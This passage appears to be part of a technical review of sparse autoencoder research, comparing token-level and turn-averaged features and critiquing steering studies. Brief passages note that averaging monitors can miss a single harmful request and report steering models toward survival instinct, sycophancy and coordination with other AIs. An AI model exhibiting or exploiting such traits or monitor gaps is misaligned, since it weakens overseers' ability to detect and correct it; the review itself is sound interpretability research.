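Temporal's features fired far more often on cue words without reasoning than on reasoning without cue words. Since R can't be below zero, their false-alarm rate was at least 48%. Joint-Chunk's features correctly fired more often on reasoning without cue words, but the gap was a modest 18 to 28 points.

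The passages were especially hard for the token-level SAEs because the instructions required the cue-only version to include words that had activated BatchTopK's and Temporal's own features, and the cue-free version to leave such words out. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that someone looking for reasoning may well encounter texts without the usual words. That justifies the test for missed reasoning, but the comparison of false alarms is uneven, because nobody wrote passages to target the weaknesses of the passage-level features. For instance, Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature might fire on any story in which plans go wrong.

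Pooling also accounts for part of the difference. A token-level feature's score was its maximum over all tokens in the document, so a single word could trigger it. Averaging BatchTopK's activations over 128-token stretches before taking the maximum, and setting a new cut-off, reduced its false alarms on backtracking cues by 24 percentage points, but also reduced its detection of the original backtracking passages by 31 points. For Temporal, the same change made a difference of at most five points.

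On the original passages, Temporal detected more reasoning than any other SAE. A feature for the usual vocabulary can be the better detector if the texts to be searched use that vocabulary.

### One set of features for a conversation turn

Der and colleagues applied the same idea to conversations in a project that Anthropic supported through its fellowship programme. Their SAE averages the internal states over one turn (one message from the user or the chatbot) and reconstructs the average. This is Mean-Chunk with a different unit of text. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations. The SAE has 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active per turn.

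Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives a practical reason for averaging first. A token-level SAE gives researchers thousands to millions of activations per transcript, many of them for "boring" matters such as syntax. With 128 active features per token, it produces 64,000 activations on a 500-token turn, compared with 128 for a turn-averaged SAE.

In one example, a chatbot gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9. The right answer is 88. The most active token-level features concern digits and numerical reasoning. One of the top turn-averaged features has the label "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues give two examples of texts that activate this feature strongly, and both are similar puzzles with wrong answers. The feature might therefore detect the error or respond to the puzzle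 alone. Changing the chatbot's reply to 88 would test this.

For a broader comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the features for 2,000 turns. In one test, it tried to pick the right turn from ten, given only the labels of the active features. In two others, it compared lists of labels with a summary of the turn in 24 categories, such as topic, tone and intent, and decided which list described the turn more completely. A fourth test used no judge and measured how similar the labels were to the entries in the summary. The last column shows the results for a mixed design described below.

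| Test | Turn-averaged | Token-level, summed | Token-level, maximum | Nested, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn picked from ten | 73.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| Completeness, comparisons won | 87.9% | 60.2% | 67.0% | 31.5% |
| Completeness, average rank of five | 2.03 | 2.36 | 2.47 | 3.36 |
| Similarity to the summary | 0.663 | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.658 |

The token-level features identify a turn best because they include its unusual words. The turn-averaged features describe it more completely, according to the judge. The 87.9% is an average over four opponents, two of which were weak. Against token-level features with maximum pooling, the turn-averaged ones won 79.7% of the time. (Anthropic gives 77% in its shorter account.)

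The size of this preference depends heavily on how the question is asked. An average rank of 2.03 among five lists means that the turn-averaged list beat about 74% of the other lists on average, compared with 88% in the pairwise comparisons. When the researchers wrote the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, the turn-averaged features won only 49% of the time. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, preferred them 83% of the time when the researchers started its answer and 63% when they didn't. Der and colleagues conclude that Sonnet is unreliable when they start its answer, which is plausible, but none of these figures is precise enough to rely on.

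The judge also read only the features' labels, which Claude had written from whole turns for one SAE and from highlighted tokens for the other. Labels based on whole turns will tend to sound more like descriptions of a turn. The similarity test has the same weakness, and the difference it found was small.

### Where in the passage?

A turn-averaged feature has one value for the whole turn. It can't show which sentence contains an apology, or whether the apology comes before or after an insult. Short events also fade. If an apology gives a signal of 2.0 on 12 tokens of a 240-token message, its strength in the average is

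2.0 × 12/240 = 0.1

A token-level feature with maximum pooling would still score 2.0. The difference hardly matters for a search over single sentences, but a monitor that averages over long messages could miss one harmful request.

Even for a property of the whole turn, weighting all tokens equally may underuse the ones that carry the most information. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that the state at a full stop carries a summary of the sentence, and that the last token of a name carries much of the information about the person or thing named.

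They also tried to keep both levels in a nested SAE, the mixed design in the table. Half of its features have to reconstruct the average of the turn, and the full set has to reconstruct every token. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, hardly more than the 0.162 of an ordinary SAE, and its error on averages was 0.116. Yet the judge found its descriptions much less complete than those from either of the other SAEs. On the similarity measure, they came second, just behind those from the turn-averaged SAE. Because the two evaluations differ so much, it is hard to say how much the nested design loses by combining the two levels.

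Luo and colleagues keep a value at every token in another way. Each feature in their SAE has a state s that carries over from one token to the next:

sⱼ(t) = λⱼ sⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the activation at the current token, and λⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns for each feature. With λ = 0.9, half of an activation's effect is gone after about seven tokens, and with λ = 0.99, after about 69. Most features decayed quickly and a few very slowly. A classifier using only the slowest features recognised the current subject nearly as well as one using features that the researchers had chosen with subject labels. A slow feature can show roughly where a subject begins, but it responds with a delay.

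*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes an SAE that produces one set of features for each step of written reasoning. The SAE also receives the earlier steps, so the features can mainly represent what the new step adds.

### A contrastive search with turn-averaged features

Der and colleagues also ran a search much like the one for paraphrases, looking for features of a chatbot's personality, such as being evil, sycophantic or concise. For each trait, they compared responses from a model instructed to show it with responses from a model instructed to avoid it. They removed features that were active on more than 20% of turns, and ranked the rest by the ratio of each feature's averages over the two sets, μᵢ⁺/μᵢ⁻.

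Many of the top features fit their traits. For the evil persona, the turn-averaged list included roleplaying as an evil character and giving instructions for harming people. For poetic responses, nearly the whole list was about verse or ornate language. Other results were much less convincing. When the model was told to make up facts, the top turn-averaged feature was for declining to predict uncertain events, which is almost the opposite. A feature for refusals and borderline harmful content was among the top ten for theatrical, concise and quantitative responses, three traits with little in common.

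The token-level SAE had similar problems. For sycophancy, its first result was a feature for dangerous or offensive content from a jailbroken chatbot. Der and colleagues suspect that the instructions changed the style of the responses in unintended ways, the same problem as with apologies that all come from one source. They didn't measure which SAE gave the better lists.

The ratio may have made this worse. A feature that averages 0.01 on one set and 0.0001 on the other has a ratio of 100, while one that averages 5 and 0.1 has a ratio of only 50. The mean difference would put the second feature far ahead.

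## Instruction features: does the feature found also change the output?

A paraphrase search scores features by when they fire, not by how they affect the model's output. A feature could fire on every apology without making the model apologise, because the model may use it only to recognise apologies. Researchers usually test for an effect on the output by steering. The results so far suggest that the features that detect a concept often differ from those that produce it.

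### Six wordings of one instruction

In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the features of instructions such as "Translate the sentence to French". They report that a steering vector from a single wording hardly worked once they reworded the instruction. So they wrote six versions of each instruction, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese. The other two English versions of the French instruction were "Provide a French translation of the given text" and "Convert this sentence to French". They did the same for instructions to translate into English or Chinese, to summarize, and to include a given keyword.

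The concept set had 800 texts, each followed by an instruction, and the comparison set had the same texts without it. He and colleagues read the activations at the last token and scored each feature by

Cⱼ = share of texts on which feature j is inactive without the instruction and active with it

This score doesn't depend on how strongly a feature activates. If the six versions are equally common, a feature that responds only to the English word "French" can't score above one half, while a feature for translation into French in any language can reach 1.

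The comparison set is much weaker because its bare texts contain no instruction at all, so features for requests in general or for the word "sentence" survive the subtraction. This evidently happened with French, where one of the top 15 features fires on text such as "How to convert the text into Hyperlinks?" and another on remarks about "both sentences". The 15th promotes fragments of computer code. Adding a different instruction after the same texts, such as one to count the words, would have removed many of these features.

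### Steering as a formula

To steer, He and colleagues added the directions of the k best features to the internal state:

h_new = h + Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ, with αᵢ = mᵢ + βsᵢ

Here mᵢ is the feature's average activation on texts with the instruction, counting only those on which it fires, and sᵢ is the standard deviation. They normally set β to 0, so each feature was added at its usual strength. The model was then given the text without the instruction, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the output followed the instruction anyway.

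Accuracy for French was zero with a single feature, whether it was the best one or one that clearly responds to translation. It stayed near zero up to five features, peaked at 15, where about 25% of outputs followed the instruction completely, and fell again with more. He et al. conclude that no single high-level concept captures an instruction. But in their formula, each added feature also makes the total push larger, which could also explain the improvement. If 15 directions are equally strong and at right angles, their sum is √15 ≈ 3.9 times as long as one of them. Testing one feature at four times its usual strength would have been a useful control.

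The paper also reports a "loose" accuracy, which also counts outputs that contain the instruction's keywords but don't follow it completely. In one comparison on French, strict accuracy was 23% and loose accuracy was 64%, so 41% of the outputs only partly followed the instruction. One of these, for a sentence about a divorce, began "French Translation: Please translate the translation into French". Another output, which counted as a failure, repeated the word "Translation" over and over. Even the example of complete success leaves out the Chinese original's statement that a soup is inedible.

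These failures make sense given where the steering took place. It worked best in the last layer. With features from the layer before, loose accuracy fell to 33%, and earlier layers produced repetitive text. After the last layer, the model only rescales the state and compares it with an output vector u_w for every word w in its vocabulary. Apart from the rescaling, the score of a word is

u_w · (h + αd) = u_w · h + α(u_w · d)

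The second term doesn't depend on the text, so steering in the last layer gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty. If French words get a bonus, the model may start in French and then translate on its own, since a French sentence after a Chinese one is plausibly a translation. If the word "Translation" gets too large a bonus, the model repeats it.

### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench*, whose detection results came up earlier, also tested steering. Wu and colleagues steered the same two Gemma models towards the same concepts while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

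3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

A zero on any of the three makes the total zero, so a model that only repeats the concept's name scores zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half. The table shows these averages beside those for detection.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
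| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by its activations | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

(For prompting, the detection figure comes from asking a language model whether the concept is present.)

A paraphrase search chooses features by their activations on example texts. Choosing features this way greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear classifier detects concepts about as well as the difference in means but steers less than half as well. A high rank in a search is therefore very weak evidence that a feature will steer the model's output.

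The difference in means also steered better than the SAE features, but it still scored poorly on a scale that goes up to 2. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels behind their concepts tend to describe tokens and miss higher-level ideas, which probably explains some of the SAE's low scores.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that *AxBench* used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect what it writes. To score a feature for each role, they first compare its direction directly with the output vectors, as in the formula for the last layer, and take the 20 tokens it would promote most by that measure.

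The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that are among these 20. For the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and push the feature very hard, to ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

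P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the push minus P without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability of one of the feature's own tokens with the push.

Two features of the smaller Gemma 2 model show how much input and output scores can differ. A layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the layer 22 feature was amplified by a suitable amount, the model continued "She saw a" with "girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". Amplifying the layer 8 feature had no visible effect until the model began to repeat "school".

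The model repeated "school", and Arad and colleagues note that it wrote as if the previous word had been "primary". So the feature does affect the output, as one would expect if it represents having just read "primary". A test that counts how often the model writes "primary" misses this effect.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were typically high and output scores near zero. In the last third, this was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both measures, and those that did often promoted a word that goes with their main token instead of the token itself. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

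A concept such as apology may therefore need two features, one from an earlier layer to recognise it and one from a later layer to produce it. A search over paraphrases targets only the first kind, though it may find the second by chance.

### How much the output score helps

Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's own tokens. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while dropping features at random made no difference. Part of this gain comes from using the same 20 tokens for both the output score and the test.

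The rerun of *AxBench* is more independent, since a language model judges whether the concept is present. These are the steering scores for two layers of the larger Gemma model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, original run | 0.322 | 0.158 |
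| ReFT-r1, original run | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (a form of fine-tuning), original run | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement by comparing the third row with the first. But the rerun scored higher than the first row even before they selected features, perhaps because the instructions differed or the judge was inconsistent. Selection itself multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. They also say that SAE features reach 90.7% of the best method's score in layer 20, but that is the ratio to LoRA's score. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and SAE features reach 87% of its score.

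*AxBench* pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average. The selected SAE features were tested only on the remaining concepts, while the other methods were tested on all the concepts. If the dropped concepts are hard for every method, the comparison favors the SAE. Recomputing the other methods' averages over only the remaining concepts would show whether this happened.

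The selection is still useful to someone who already has a list of candidate features, because it needs no examples of the concept and takes about six seconds per feature. It can indicate that a feature for apologies won't steer the output, but it doesn't find a replacement.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report SAE scores close to LoRA's on *AxBench* when a supervised procedure both selects and labels the features. Together with the previous study, this partial rebuttal makes it likely that the original result understated what SAE features can do.

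### Using the SAE to clean a concept vector

An SAE can also help without supplying the steering direction itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start from a difference-in-means vector and remove the features that differ least between the two sets. In the notation of the first section, the result is

v_k = Σ (μᵢ⁺ − μᵢ⁻) dᵢ + (difference in average error)

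where the sum now covers only the k features with the largest absolute difference. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B had 131,072 features, and k ranged from 1,000 to 10,000. The omitted terms are by definition the smallest ones, so v_k may not be very different from v.

The test used 50 prompts for each of six kinds of behaviour. The success rate is the number of additional outputs that show the intended behaviour after steering, divided by 50.

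| Behaviour | Plain vector | Best of four values of k | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38% | 46% | 40.5% |
| Refusal | 34% | 32% | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 26% | 22.5% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 22% | 19% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Corrigibility | 14% | 18% | 13.5% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best value of k, which gives an average gain of six percentage points. Anyone applying the method would have to choose k in advance, and the average gain over all four values is only two points, or one prompt in 50. With vectors from a linear classifier, the cleaning sometimes made results worse. For coordination with other AIs, success fell from 24% to at most 12%.

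Another experiment supports the idea behind the method somewhat better. When the researchers amplified the features they had classed as noise, steering generally became less successful. This shows that a large amount of noise harms steering, but not that the ordinary amount matters much.

### How large a push the model notices

If a model uses a direction in its computation, a small push along it should have a noticeable effect. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, researchers used this test to compare three kinds of direction: differences in means between two sets of 30 matched prompts (such as the same sentence openings in English and Mandarin), SAE features, and differences between random texts. They rotated the internal state in an early layer towards each direction by increasing angles, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the state near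 the end of the model moved.

The differences in means changed the output at much smaller angles than the SAE features did. Most of the SAE features did no better than the random directions. The result was similar for male and female, and for two programming languages. It also held for features that fire strongly on the opposite set, the ones a contrastive search would return. In Qwen, a turn of about 20 degrees from English towards Mandarin made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

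This suggests that the model does not respond in any special way to single SAE features, at least in early layers. It fits the finding that features in early layers have output scores near zero. But the three contrasts are broad properties of a whole text and probably involve many features, so a single feature was at a disadvantage. Pushing along a group of features from the same contrast would be a fairer comparison.

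### One feature, different effects

Steering with a fixed direction assumes that a feature does much the same thing in every prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B with three SAEs in layer 12. For each prompt on which a feature fired, they removed the feature from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. They then compared these changes across up to 64 prompts per feature. If a feature always promotes the same words, the changes point in the same direction and their average cosine similarity is close to 1.

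Hoang and colleagues expected the answer to depend on a feature's role. They call a feature value-like if it carries a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. Removing a copying feature should lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and these two changes have almost nothing in common.

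The study of pointer-like features used four tasks, including translation from examples in the prompt, and selected the features that fired on at least 90% of the prompts. Only three of the 239 selections had a single stable direction, and none of the 57 from the translation task did. Yet removing 14 of the features together reduced accuracy on translation from 100% to 72.9%, while removing equally active features chosen at random left it at 98.2%. Following an instruction to translate is similar to translating from examples, so adding a fixed vector may be a poor way to imitate the instruction, which could be one reason for *SAIF*'s modest results.

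Value-like features did little better. Of the 10,632 that fired on enough prompts, 25 had a single stable direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects mostly confined to a few directions.

Layer 12 is near the middle of the model, where Arad and colleagues found low output scores, so stable effects may be more common in later layers. In the last layer, the fixed bonus for each word makes stable effects almost unavoidable. The selection of pointer-like features had no comparison set, so it would include features that are always active. Such features probably don't explain the drop in accuracy, because the random controls had similar firing rates, but some of the 239 may have had no particular role in the tasks.

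### What a steering test can show

Suppose a feature merely promotes the word "sorry". Adding b to a word's score multiplies its odds by eᵇ, so with b = 7, a probability of 0.1% becomes about 52%. After writing "I'm sorry", the model will usually complete the apology even without the feature's help. A judge would see fluent, sincere apologies and might conclude that the feature represents apologising. The same problem arose with reasoning features, where promoting "wait" could improve the answers.

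One control is to prevent the model from writing "sorry". If steering still produces "Please forgive me for breaking your cup", the feature does more than promote that word. The ban has to cover related words too, since a feature may promote several of them. Another control is to steer with a feature for an unrelated concept at the same strength, which shows how often the judge reports apologies when there is no reason to expect any.

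When steering fails, the feature may still represent the concept. The steering may be too weak or too strong, the concept may be split over several features, or the model may use the feature only to understand what it reads. A better test for the last case is to remove the feature while the model reads an apology, then ask the model whether the speaker apologised. If the model answers incorrectly, but still answers correctly when other equally active features are removed instead, the feature contributes to recognising apologies even if it never makes the model write one. If the model answers correctly without the feature, the test is inconclusive, because other features may carry the same information.
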